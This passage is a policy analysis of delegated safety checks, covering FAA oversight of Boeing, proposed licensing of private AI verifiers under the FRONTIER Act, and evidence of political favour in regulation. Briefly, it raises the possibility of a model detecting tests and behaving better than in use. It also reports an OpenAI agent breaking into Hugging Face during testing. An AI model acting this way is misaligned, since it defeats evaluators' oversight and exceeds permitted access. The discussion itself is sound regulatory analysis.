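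These findings are strong evidence that delegation contributed to the failure, but not that it was the main cause. Democratic staff wrote the report. Earlier in 2020, an advisory committee appointed by the transportation secretary had judged the certification system effective and supported delegation, while recommending improvements. Boeing also admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived FAA officials about MCAS. Those officials were government employees, so the pilots could have misled the FAA in the same way even if it had delegated nothing.

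Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had followed the rules. The committee took this as evidence that the rules needed repair.

### The 2020 reform and the missing bolts

In October 2018, a few weeks before the first crash, Congress passed a law that pressed the FAA to delegate more. It reversed direction in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change a plane's flight path without a command from the crew. The law also gives the FAA a say in who joins a manufacturer's delegated unit, lets the unit's members speak directly to FAA staff, and penalises supervisors who interfere with their work.

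The law did not end the conflict of interest, because Boeing still pays the people who check it. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the law reported that Boeing had reorganised these employees' unit in a way that made retaliation against them less likely but still possible.

By then, the 737 MAX had suffered another serious accident. On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane shortly after take-off, but nobody died. Boeing's workers had opened the panel during production to allow a repair, then closed it without refitting four bolts, and nobody had made the required record of the work.

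When this accident happened, FAA inspectors were issuing the airworthiness certificate for every new 737 MAX themselves, since the agency had stopped delegating that job to Boeing in 2019. Cabin lining hid the missing bolts, and without a record of the repair, an inspector at the end of the production line had little reason to look for them. Taking back certification did not help because the failure happened earlier, in the factory.

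*FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), a report by the Transportation Department's inspector general, concluded that the FAA's processes for overseeing Boeing's factories were "not effective". The FAA had by then capped production of the 737 MAX. It let output rise again in October 2025 and said its oversight would not change, Fortune (2025) reported.

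### Giving the power back

The FAA withdrew Boeing's delegated power to issue final certificates for two aircraft, and has now returned it. It never took away all of Boeing's delegated powers.

| Date | Who issued final certificates |
|---|---|
| November 2019 | The FAA takes over for the 737 MAX |
| February 2022 | The FAA takes over for the 787, after production defects |
| September 2025 | Boeing and the FAA alternate weeks for some planes of both types |
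| July 2026 | Boeing takes over for all planes of both types |

FAA officials had tried to return the power to Boeing in August 2023, five months before the panel blew out. The inspector general found that they had no objective criteria for that decision, and that problems found in 737 inspections were increasing. For the 787, they had relied on only three inspections, according to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, on the travel blog View from the Wing.

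The second attempt, the "limited delegation" that the FAA (2025) announced, was much better. Boeing and government inspectors certified planes from the same factories in alternate weeks, much as state and federal examiners take turns examining American banks. After eight months, the FAA (2026) reported that the two groups' findings about quality were "comparable".

If Boeing's staff had been approving planes without properly checking them, they should have found fewer faults than the FAA did. But the FAA's announcement gave no figures, and Boeing's staff knew that the comparison would decide whether they regained the power to approve planes. They might be less careful now that the comparison has ended. Similar results could also mean that both groups were missing the same faults, as an inspector from either group could have missed the bolts.

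The FAA says it will keep inspecting and auditing Boeing's production. It could also continue the comparison by certifying one in five planes itself, chosen at random, the same proportion as the back-checks in Gujarat. That would take fewer inspectors than alternating weeks, and Boeing would not know in advance which planes the FAA would examine.

Pressure on Boeing's delegated staff appears to have continued after the 2020 law. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for hundreds of violations. It said that in one case a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the delegated unit to approve a 737 MAX that the member had found did not meet standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule. Boeing later paid the fine, but the payment was not disclosed (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed*). The fine is less than a tenth of what an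 airline pays for one 737 MAX, so it would be a weak deterrent without the threat of losing delegated powers or having production capped.

The inspector general has since opened another audit of how the FAA supervises Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers, according to *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen* in the German trade publication airliners.de.

### Why governments delegate anyway

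The FAA could not do all of this work itself. According to View from the Wing, it has about 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers. These figures are rough, and most Boeing engineers do not work on certification, but the FAA would still have far fewer engineers if it doubled its staff. Someone who has spent five years designing a flight-control system will also understand it better than an official who has spent a month reading about it. Delegation lets the FAA save its own experts for unusual designs.

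Commercial flying has also become very safe while regulators have relied on delegation. Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague estimated that there was about one death per 350,000 passenger boardings worldwide in 1968–1977, and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a period that includes both 737 MAX crashes.

That record shows that delegation is compatible with very high safety, but not that delegation caused it. Better engines, pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigations all contributed. European regulators delegate too, so there is no obvious group of similar countries without delegation to compare against. Manufacturers also learn about their mistakes quickly, because their planes make thousands of flights a day and a crash is impossible to hide. Boeing lost far more from the grounding of the 737 MAX than any regulator has fined it.

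### What would carry over to AI

The argument from expertise applies at least as strongly to frontier AI. A developer's staff know how they trained a model, which tests it failed and what they changed afterwards. An agency such as CAISI would struggle to hire enough people with that knowledge, so it might have to let the developer's employees do some of the checking.

But the FAA delegates checks against detailed engineering standards, which its own engineers understand and can use to review a delegate's work. AI has few such standards, least of all for loss of control, so an employee who checks a model for that risk has to decide what counts as safe as well as whether the model meets that standard. An AI developer may also get much less warning from small accidents than Boeing does, and it replaces its products much faster.

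Back-checks might work better for AI than for pollution in one respect. A factory's emissions vary from day to day, so an honest auditor and an honest back-checker can get different readings, but a saved copy of a model doesn't change. A second team could run the same test on the same copy. If both teams had the same access and tools, a large difference in their scores would be hard to explain innocently. The licensing body could check records of training compute or security incidents in a similar way.

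A judgement would be harder to back-check, because two honest teams can read the same safety case and disagree about whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the first team's pay depended on matching the second team's conclusion, it would have a reason to guess that conclusion instead of reporting its own. Both teams could also agree and be wrong, for example if a model detected that it was being tested and behaved better than it would in use.

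Randomly assigning auditors to AI developers would also be harder. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, so no single plant mattered much to an auditor. Suppose three firms audit five frontier developers. A single developer might provide more than half of an auditor's income, and could influence the auditor without threatening to leave. Paying auditors from a central fund would weaken that influence. But a newly assigned auditor might need months to understand a developer's systems, and developers would worry about an auditor who had just seen a competitor's secrets. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where the work is complex.

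Having only a few auditors could help, since a large auditor has more reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept this, but note that having few firms did not keep American financial auditors and credit-rating agencies reliable. An AI developer can't change auditors as quickly as a driver can change garages, but it could still choose a lenient one at the start, and auditors would know that.

Better auditing would also do less good if officials ignored the results. In Gujarat, the plants that cut their pollution were mostly those that risked being closed or losing their electricity. An AI developer that expected to release its model whatever the auditor found would have little reason to fix the problems, even if the auditor reported them honestly.

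## Would licensing private verifiers work better than licensing developers?

Auditors who depend on a developer for business have a reason to be lenient, and a government would struggle to hire enough specialists to replace them. Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield suggested another arrangement in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). The government would decide what results it wanted and license several private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators.

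The private regulators would choose their own methods, such as risk assessments, complaint procedures or special hardware. They could pay an expert more than a civil servant earns, and could change a test without waiting for an agency to rewrite its rules. In practice, they would compete for clients on price and convenience rather than on how well they achieved the public goals, so the government would have to notice when a regulator won clients by being lenient.

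Licensing private regulators could work where accidents are common. If a government licensed them for self-driving cars, it could count crashes and learn fairly quickly which regulators' clients had too many. It couldn't judge the regulators of frontier developers this way, because a regulator whose clients went five years without a catastrophe might be good or just lucky. The later paper, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), accepts that such markets will not work in all circumstances. A revised version notes that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who had long wanted to leave AI regulation to industry, called in 2024 for a market in AI testing companies.

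### Which developers would need a verifier?

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would have the Commerce Department license private verifiers. The bill puts developers into three tiers, based on training compute and on their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
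| Large | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; file a yearly disclosure statement; hire a compliance auditor every year |
| Very large | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

A new under secretary of commerce could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If a small company learned to train a dangerous model for $500 million, it would not need a verifier unless Congress changed the law.

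The compliance auditor checks whether a developer follows its own framework, while the verifier judges whether the framework, the management and the safeguards are good enough. The verifier also has to assess models that the developer uses only internally.

To pass, a developer must reduce risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, in one of several listed ways. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping someone kill 10,000 people, the expected loss would be ten lives a year. A verifier that expected the model to save 50 lives a year through medical research could approve it, while one that gave less weight to research that hasn't happened yet could refuse. The under secretary could write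 rules to narrow such disagreements, but as the bill stands, a private firm would decide how much danger the public should accept.

### Getting and losing a verifier's licence

An applicant must submit a plan that describes its tests, its staff's qualifications, its subcontractors and how it will keep its methods up to date. Before granting a licence, the under secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. The government would need fewer specialists than if it examined every developer itself, but those specialists would have to know enough to recognise a bad test.

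The under secretary must revoke the licence if the plan proves misleading, the verifier loses its independence, or its methods become obsolete. A verifier can also lose its licence if a model it assessed proves to have inadequate safeguards. It can defend itself by showing that it identified the weakness and recommended adequate repairs that the developer failed to make. This gives the verifier a good reason to look for faults, but it may also lead a cautious one to recommend every repair it can think of, creating unnecessary work for a sound developer.

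Victims of a catastrophe could not sue a verifier for carelessness. They would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct had caused a death or serious injury. Without some protection, a single lawsuit could bankrupt a verifier, and few firms would want the work. But the bill also sets no fines for verifiers, so losing the licence is almost the only penalty for doing the job badly.

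Several grounds for revocation closely resemble those in California's SB 813, a bill that state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. The original version would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and developers that obtained it would have had a defence in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. Another California bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would have let the public report misconduct. This is closer to registration than to licensing. Illinois has enacted SB 315, which requires independent audits.

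### Who chooses, who pays and who checks again?

Under the Frontier Act, each very large developer would choose its own verifier. The bill does not specify who pays, but the developer presumably would, since it does the hiring. For the yearly compliance audit, the bill forbids a developer to make payment depend on the result, and the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. The section on verifiers contains neither rule, and it does not stop a developer from replacing a strict verifier with a more lenient one. The under secretary has to write rules on conflicts of interest and could use them to close both gaps.

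The under secretary could order a back-check at any time, in which a different licensed verifier could do a new assessment to reproduce the original verifier's findings. But the bill sets no minimum number of back-checks, so an under secretary with a tight budget could order none. In Gujarat, by contrast, the researchers re-checked a fixed share of the readings.

Whoever orders the repeat assessments would also have to keep the choice of targets secret. In 2019, the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included using stolen information about which of its audits the US audit regulator planned to inspect. Former employees of the regulator had helped KPMG get the information.

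| Design | Who selects the verifier? | Who pays? | Who re-checks? | What costs it its licence? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | The AI company | The AI company | Government | Failing to achieve the government's goals | Only if the government delegates that power |
| Frontier Act | The developer | Presumably the developer | Under secretary, when she chooses | Bad methods, lost independence, missed weaknesses | No, but it must refer imminent risks |
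| SB 813, original form | The developer, if it wants certification | Presumably the developer | Attorney general | Similar grounds, plus serious harm from a certified model | No, but it can withdraw certification |

### After a bad report

A verifier that finds a developer's security too weak must send its report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, so the developer can't ask for a more favorable version before the government sees it. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the verifier has another seven to say whether that is enough.

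The developer can release its next model even if the verifier objects. The bill would fine developers up to $1 million a day for denying access, missing a report or misrepresenting their response, but not for rejecting the verifier's advice. The developer has to publish a redacted version of the report, so customers and journalists might press it to make the recommended changes. That pressure might not be enough to sway a company earning billions.

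A verifier that discovers an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then restrict or suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A first order lasts up to 45 days, and the developer can demand a hearing where the secretary must justify it. A later order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only after a new finding. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully defies an order could go to prison for ten years.

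In each order, the secretary must state the conditions for lifting it. Members of Congress had to ask for that information about the export controls on Anthropic. The bill also makes these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This rule might not have prevented the controls on Anthropic, because officials could have argued that diversion to foreign military intelligence was a different reason.

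Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes this kind of verification, supports the bill. It argues that the technology changes too fast for fixed rules, and that competing verifiers can improve their methods as long as the government revokes the licences of those whose work fails. But it wants officials to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. ARI's plan already includes one, the duty to stop work during a dispute over a safeguard.

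Congress could instead bar very large developers from releasing a model without a favourable opinion from their verifier. Verifiers would then have much of the power of a licensing body. But developers would have far more to gain from finding a lenient verifier, so the rules on how verifiers are hired and paid would matter even more than in the present bill.

### Paying verifiers who find nothing

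A good verifier may find few violations because its clients know that it would catch them. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to compare two ways a government could pay verifiers in that situation. A "bounty" pays a verifier only when it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" incentive always pays, but the government takes the money back if the verifier misses an unsafe company.

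In their main example, careful work costs a verifier 1 unit more than careless work and gives it a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company. A careless verifier catches nobody. The government's payment is 1.2 units. Their formulas then give these profits:

| What the AI companies do | Bounty, careful verifier | Bounty, careless verifier | Vigilant, careful verifier | Vigilant, careless verifier |
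|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cut corners | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Cut corners only if the verifier is careless | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Never cut corners | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

When companies adjust their behavior to their verifier, a careful verifier paid a bounty for catching violators deters every company, so it catches nobody and loses money. Raising the bounty would not help, because the verifier never receives it. Under the vigilant scheme, a careful verifier makes a small profit and a careless rival makes none.

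The vigilant scheme still has a weakness, shown in the last row. If companies never cut corners, a careless verifier gets paid for doing nothing. In Bova and colleagues' simulations, verifiers sometimes became complacent as a result, and companies began cutting corners again. The scheme therefore reduced unsafe behaviour but did not eliminate it.

The results depend on several assumptions:

- Companies can see how careful their verifier is before they decide how to behave.
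- The simulations match companies with verifiers, so no company can leave a strict verifier for a lenient one. The extra cost of careful work stands in for any business that strictness loses.
- There are 50 companies and 50 verifiers, which learn by copying more successful competitors. The real market for frontier AI is much smaller.
- The government discovers every unsafe company that a verifier misses.

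The last assumption matters a great deal, because a careless verifier would usually keep its money if the government discovered only a quarter of the misses. In a simple extension of the model, the payment would then have to be more than four times the extra cost of careful work, instead of just above it. The Frontier Act offers verifiers no government payment, but the possible loss of a valuable licence could have the same effect if the under secretary finds out what verifiers miss.

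Bova and colleagues also compared the market with a government that examined companies itself. The government deterred dangerous behaviour more than the market did, but it also slowed more companies whose risks were worth taking. Both results follow from the model's assumption that the government always examines every company carefully, whereas private verifiers can stop when the work isn't profitable. Real public examiners also cut back, as the Federal Reserve did at Silicon Valley Bank, so the comparison probably exaggerates both how safe and how burdensome direct regulation would be.

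The case for a market also depends on who would suffer in a disaster. In one illustration, Bova and colleagues assumed that unsafe language models had about a 50% chance of causing a disaster, and that companies could develop them four times as fast by skipping precautions. In their model, private regulation would mostly slow useful work, because they counted only the harm to the company responsible. When they added large harms to the public, the market did much better.

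### Who could do the job?

The people best able to examine a frontier model have often worked for a company that builds them. They may still own its shares, have friends there or want to return. The Frontier Act requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry but leaves the under secretary to define independence. If she excluded everyone who had recently worked for a developer, she might have very few qualified applicants. More people could apply if she instead required examiners to sell their shares and wait a year or two before joining a client. The study of American bank examiners found that industry ties aren't always associated with leniency.

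Bova and colleagues also worry that AI companies might buy promising verification start-ups. The verifier would lose its independence and therefore its licence, but the developer would still have removed a strict examiner from the market and hired its staff.

The bill allows a verifier to subcontract parts of an assessment, such as tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The subcontractor must meet the same independence rules, and the verifier remains responsible for the result. A small verifier could therefore assess a large developer without employing every kind of specialist.

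The market for verifiers would probably still be tiny. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes a sponsor as saying the bill focuses on a "handful" of companies. If there were six very large developers and a verifier needed two clients to survive, there would be room for three verifiers. If the under secretary then revoked one verifier's licence, two developers would need a new verifier at once, and the remaining two might not have the staff to take them on.

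Accounting shows how having few examiners can protect a bad one. Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice, leaving four large accounting firms. Three years later, one of the four, KPMG, admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters, and prosecutors agreed to defer the charges in return for $456 million and reforms. A conviction might have left only three firms to audit most of America's largest companies. A commerce official overseeing only three verifiers would have a similar reason to hesitate before punishing one of them.

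A shortage of verifiers could also delay the whole system. Developers would not need a verifier until a year after the under secretary had licensed the first one with room for a client. If nobody qualified, the requirement would never take effect. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office would report every year on how many verifiers there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. Congress would therefore learn about a shortage, but it would have to pass another law if the under secretary could not fix it.

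### State laws and the next Congress

The Frontier Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The draft already required developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo audits by verifiers that the Commerce Department would oversee, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). It would also have stopped states from regulating AI models for three years, but let them regulate how people use AI.

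One safety group said the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A group of 203 state lawmakers opposed the freeze on state laws and warned that technology companies would use it in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the safety rules became the Frontier Act. The Act's ban on state laws is narrower than the June draft's, covering only disclosure, audits and incident reporting connected with catastrophic risk, but it has no end date. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the ban targets.

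The ban would apply as soon as the bill became law, but the federal compliance audits would not start for a year, and the assessments by licensed verifiers could start much later. If Illinois had to stop enforcing its audit requirement in the meantime, developers there would face less outside scrutiny than before. State lawmakers would also lose the chance to try other ways of choosing or paying auditors. Frontier audits fall on companies that can afford them, which weakens the technology industry's argument that a single national standard is needed because conflicting state rules are expensive, particularly for small companies.

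In November, Trahan proposed letting states keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the new text by the end of the month. If the change becomes law, Illinois could keep its audits while the federal government looked for verifiers. Developers might then have to satisfy two sets of examiners, but officials could compare their findings, as researchers did with state and federal bank examiners.

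Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the next Congress while Trump remains president. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

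Representative Ted Lieu is drafting his own bill on testing and auditing. He has also introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, without involving a private verifier. The bill covers only systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. That break-in began during a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

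## Does political favour change who is approved and who is inspected?

A company with political connections may get a licence sooner than its rivals or pay smaller fines. That alone does not show favour, because a well-run company may have both good lobbyists and good safety engineers, and deserve easier treatment. Researchers have tried to separate favour from merit in studies of nuclear plants, air pollution and patents.

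### Nuclear plants whose owners spent on politics

Gordon and Hafer (2005), in *Flexing Muscle*, suggest that companies spend money on politics partly to show regulators that they are willing to fight. An agency that expects a fight over every finding may prefer to inspect other companies. In their model, large political donors comply with the rules less than small donors do, yet the agency monitors them less.

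A study of 63 privately operated American nuclear plants compared the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspections with the political spending of the plants' parent companies. It found strong evidence that the big donors were less compliant and less closely monitored. Better-run plants would not explain the lighter monitoring, because the donors should then have been more compliant.

The study's main weakness is that the companies chose how much to spend on politics. Large utilities may spend more and also differ from small ones in ways that affect inspections, and 63 plants are too few to rule out many such differences. The model's explanation also doesn't depend on anyone returning a favour. Inspectors might avoid a combative company just to save time, which would leave the public no safer than if they were returning a favour.

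### Polluters whose candidates barely won

Companies choose which politicians to support, so those with political connections may differ from those without them in other ways. *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement* (Heitz, Wang and Wang, 2021) reduces this problem by studying companies that donated to candidates in congressional races won by less than five percentage points, from 1980 to 2010. Luck partly decides such close races, so companies that gained a connection when their candidate narrowly won should otherwise have been similar to those whose candidate narrowly lost. The paper examines how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and state authorities then enforced the Clean Air Act against both groups.

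The connected companies faced just as many investigations, but fewer and smaller penalties. When the share of a company's candidates who won was about 32 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), its total penalties the next year were about 4.4% lower. By the same estimate, a company whose candidates all won would pay about 13% less in penalties than one whose candidates all lost.

Cleaner factories don't seem to explain the gap. Air monitors within two miles of the plants showed no clear difference in any regulated pollutant, and the one weak sign of a difference was higher carbon monoxide near the connected companies' plants. Penalties fell more for large donors and for companies whose candidates joined committees that oversee the EPA or its budget. A company's penalties rose when a politician it had supported later lost office.

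A 4.4% discount is modest, though Heitz and colleagues call the effect large. The figure is also rough because many companies paid no penalty in a given year. The method can't measure the value of a safe seat, which might bring more influence than a narrow win. The researchers caution that the results may not apply to private companies or to other kinds of environmental penalty.

The nuclear study found less monitoring of donors, while the EPA study found that the agency investigated connected and unconnected companies equally. The results may differ because regulators use their discretion at different stages, or because unmeasured differences between the utilities partly explain the nuclear result. The EPA study has the better design, and its finding means that an agency can inspect everyone equally and still show favour when it decides how to respond to the faults it finds.

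### Examiners and their next employers

Officials may also favour a company because they hope to work there. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) links US patent examiners' decisions on more than a million applications to the examiners' later jobs. Nearly all the examiners who left to practise patent law joined law firms, which file applications for inventors and would benefit from a reputation for winning patents.

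| Law firm that filed the application | Rise in grant rate, in percentage points, across all models | Same, comparing each examiner with herself |
|---|---|---|
| Later hired the examiner | 8.5 to 11.9 | 8.5 to 9.1 |
| Another firm in the future employer's ZIP code | 4.2 to 7.5 | 4.2 to 5.0 |
| Another firm elsewhere in the same city | 1.0 to 3.4 | 1.0 to 2.3 |

The Patent Office granted 63% of the applications in the data, so the first row shows a rise of roughly 13 to 18% over that rate. Examiners seem to have been lenient towards both the firm that later hired them and other firms that might have.

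A less suspicious explanation is that an examiner came to admire a firm that filed good applications, granted them on their merits and later applied for a job there. The researchers looked for evidence against this in several ways:

- **Timing.** In years of weak job growth, examiners granted about 7 points more to their future employers. In years of strong growth, when firms were hiring, the gap was 16 points.
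- **Geography.** People often want to work near where they studied. Examiners who later left granted more patents to firms near their old universities, but examiners who stayed at the Patent Office did not.
- **Quality.** Later patents cited the ones granted to future employers 21 to 27% less often. If those applications had been unusually good, they should have attracted more citations.

Together these findings make simple admiration an unlikely explanation, although citations are an imperfect measure of quality. The findings don't show that anybody struck a deal, because an examiner who is about to ask a firm for a job may just avoid annoying it.

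Other agencies fit this pattern less well. The study of American bank examiners found no sign that they were lenient in the hope of a job. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite research showing that law firms defending companies against the US securities regulator tend to hire its tougher lawyers. An official who wants to impress an employer with her skill has a reason to be strict. Leniency probably helps an official's job prospects more when the employer gains directly from each approval, as a patent firm does.

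A frontier AI developer would gain even more from an approval, and few other employers would need an examiner's skills, so every company she examined might be a prospective employer. But leaving aside patents granted to their future employers, patent examiners who later left for law firms granted patents that attracted 6 to 9% more citations than their colleagues' patents. A ban on later jobs might therefore keep some of the best people from becoming examiners.

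### Faster drug reviews for companies that cut prices

In June 2025, the FDA launched the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher programme. A voucher promises a drug company a decision in one or two months, when reviews usually take at least six. The drug has to support "U.S. national interests", and a company can apply with a 350-word statement, according to *Legal questions swirl around FDA's new expedited drug program*, an Associated Press investigation carried by The Independent.

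The FDA's priority voucher program counts lower prices as a national interest. The White House repeatedly announced vouchers for companies alongside price cuts they had agreed to. Several people involved said that FDA staff had to rush to vet vouchers for Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk in time for President Trump's news conference about their obesity drugs. BioSpace's *FDA’s Commissioner’s Priority Voucher Program ‘Shrouded in Secrecy,’ Democratic Rep Says* reports that the FDA also gave Johnson & Johnson a voucher the company had not applied for.

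The exchange of price cuts for vouchers is well documented, and the administration did not hide it. A government can reasonably want cheaper medicines, but a price cut is no evidence that a drug is safe, and a company that refuses to cut prices may wait longer even if its drug is equally good.

Critics also allege that politics has influenced the approvals themselves. Representative Jake Auchincloss, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote that the FDA's political leaders had made these decisions "almost wholly" on their own. He said the agency had not released financial disclosures for the eight senior officials who vote on vouchers (The Independent, 2026, *House lawmaker raises new concerns over FDA's ultra-fast drug review program*). Richard Pazdur, who briefly led the FDA's drug centre in late 2025, said the firewall between political appointees and reviews had been breached (Sutter, 2026,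 *Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher Program Reflects US FDA Review Politicization, Pazdur Says*).

FDA leaders told staff that the agency's drug centres still make the approval decisions, using their normal processes. A spokesman for the health department said the voucher programme puts rigorous scientific review first. The FDA did delay its reviews of two drugs with vouchers, partly over safety concerns that included a patient's death. But staff reviewing an obesity pill said they had been told they could skip some regulatory steps, and several senior officials declined to sign off on approvals because they doubted the programme was legal.

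This is good evidence of pressure on reviewers, but it does not show that a voucher got an unsafe drug approved. Companies with vouchers went to the front of the queue for reasons unrelated to safety. The claim that some of them also faced a lower standard is unproven.

Barrie (2026) reports in *FDA puts commissioner’s priority voucher framework on ice* that the FDA put the voucher programme on hold in November 2026. Marty Makary, the commissioner who created it, had resigned in May. Bascom and Cooper (2026) report in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* that Sara Brenner will be the next acting commissioner. She was on the panel that awarded the vouchers.

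### Bank charters for the president's allies

The allegations about bank charters involve people much closer to the president. In October 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which licenses national banks, gave preliminary approval to Erebor, a bank for technology and cryptocurrency companies, about four months after receiving its application. One of Erebor's founders, the defence entrepreneur Palmer Luckey, had raised money for Trump's campaigns.

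In January 2026, World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that Trump and his sons helped found, applied through a subsidiary for a national trust charter. The charter would let the subsidiary issue the company's digital dollar and hold customers' assets, but not take ordinary deposits.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, accused regulators of rushing Erebor's approval. She asked the comptroller, Jonathan Gould, to delay World Liberty's application until Trump gave up his financial interest in the company. Gould refused and said the OCC would treat the application like any other. He had presented Erebor's approval as proof that the agency no longer imposed blanket barriers on banks that deal in digital assets.

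The conflict of interest is undisputed. The president appoints the comptroller and can dismiss him, and Trump's family would profit from the charter. Even an honest official would find it hard to refuse that application. But the conflict is not evidence that Trump or anyone else told the OCC what to decide, or that the agency asked less of either company than it would have asked of an applicant with no ties to Trump.

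The OCC's other decisions suggest a mandate to promote growth at least as much as they suggest political favour. In December 2025, it conditionally approved five cryptocurrency trust banks on one day, including one belonging to the investment firm Fidelity. If the OCC had become more willing to approve all applicants, Erebor might have won approval without political connections. But the five are an imperfect comparison because Ripple and Circle, which owned two of them, had donated to Trump's inauguration. A fairer test would compare waiting times and charter conditions for politically connected and unconnected applicants with similar finances.

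Cryptocurrency companies say the previous administration ran a campaign to cut their lawful industry off from banking. In letters sent in 2022 and 2023, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation asked more than 20 banks to pause or hold back from cryptocurrency business. Regulators had a reasonable safety argument, since several large cryptocurrency firms collapsed in 2022. As with Erebor, the letters show what the officials did, but not whether they would have treated a more popular industry the same way.

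### Money and jobs in AI policy

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described companies shaping which issues policymakers discuss, 13 mentioned lobbying and other advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academics. The experts worried mainly that this influence would leave AI with weak regulation or none. The interviews provide informed opinion about how influence works, but don't measure how much policy it changed. The United States had no body that licensed AI developers, so the experts couldn't describe how one had treated its applicants.

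Companies have since spent much more. OpenAI's reported federal lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to about $3 million in 2025, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to a similar amount. Election spending is far larger. In 2025, investors and executives, including OpenAI president Greg Brockman, committed more than $100 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state laws on AI. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to a fund that supports Trump. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

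The industry is therefore not lobbying for a single policy. The money shows that companies think government decisions about AI are worth a great deal, but not that it bought any of them. Researchers could eventually use close elections to test whether it did, as they did for polluters, but there are so few frontier developers that they would have very little data.

People also move between AI companies and the government. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, joined Anthropic in 2025. Paul Christiano, who led the institute's work on AI safety, had earlier been a researcher at OpenAI. These moves create the same incentives that patent examiners face, but nobody has linked the officials' individual decisions to their jobs at AI companies, as Tabakovic and Wollmann did for patent examiners and the firms that hired them.

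Hiring Kelly, who had served under President Biden, did not protect Anthropic from the export controls of 2026. A connection to one administration may be worthless or even harmful under the next. A company that falls out with the government can also be treated more harshly, but outsiders can't tell whether officials were punishing Anthropic or thought its models were more dangerous.

A developer can change its behaviour without knowing which explanation is right. If its managers think that arguing with the government could prevent a release, they may stop opposing policies they consider dangerous, or accept conditions they would otherwise challenge. The licensing body's records would show only that the developer cooperated and was approved quickly.

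## How could an outsider tell that a licensing body had drifted?

A body that licenses frontier AI developers might approve only fifteen companies or models in its first few years. That is too few for an outsider to tell whether its standards have fallen by counting the licence holders that later cause a disaster, though this method can work for a city that licenses thousands of restaurants.

### Fifteen approvals and no disaster

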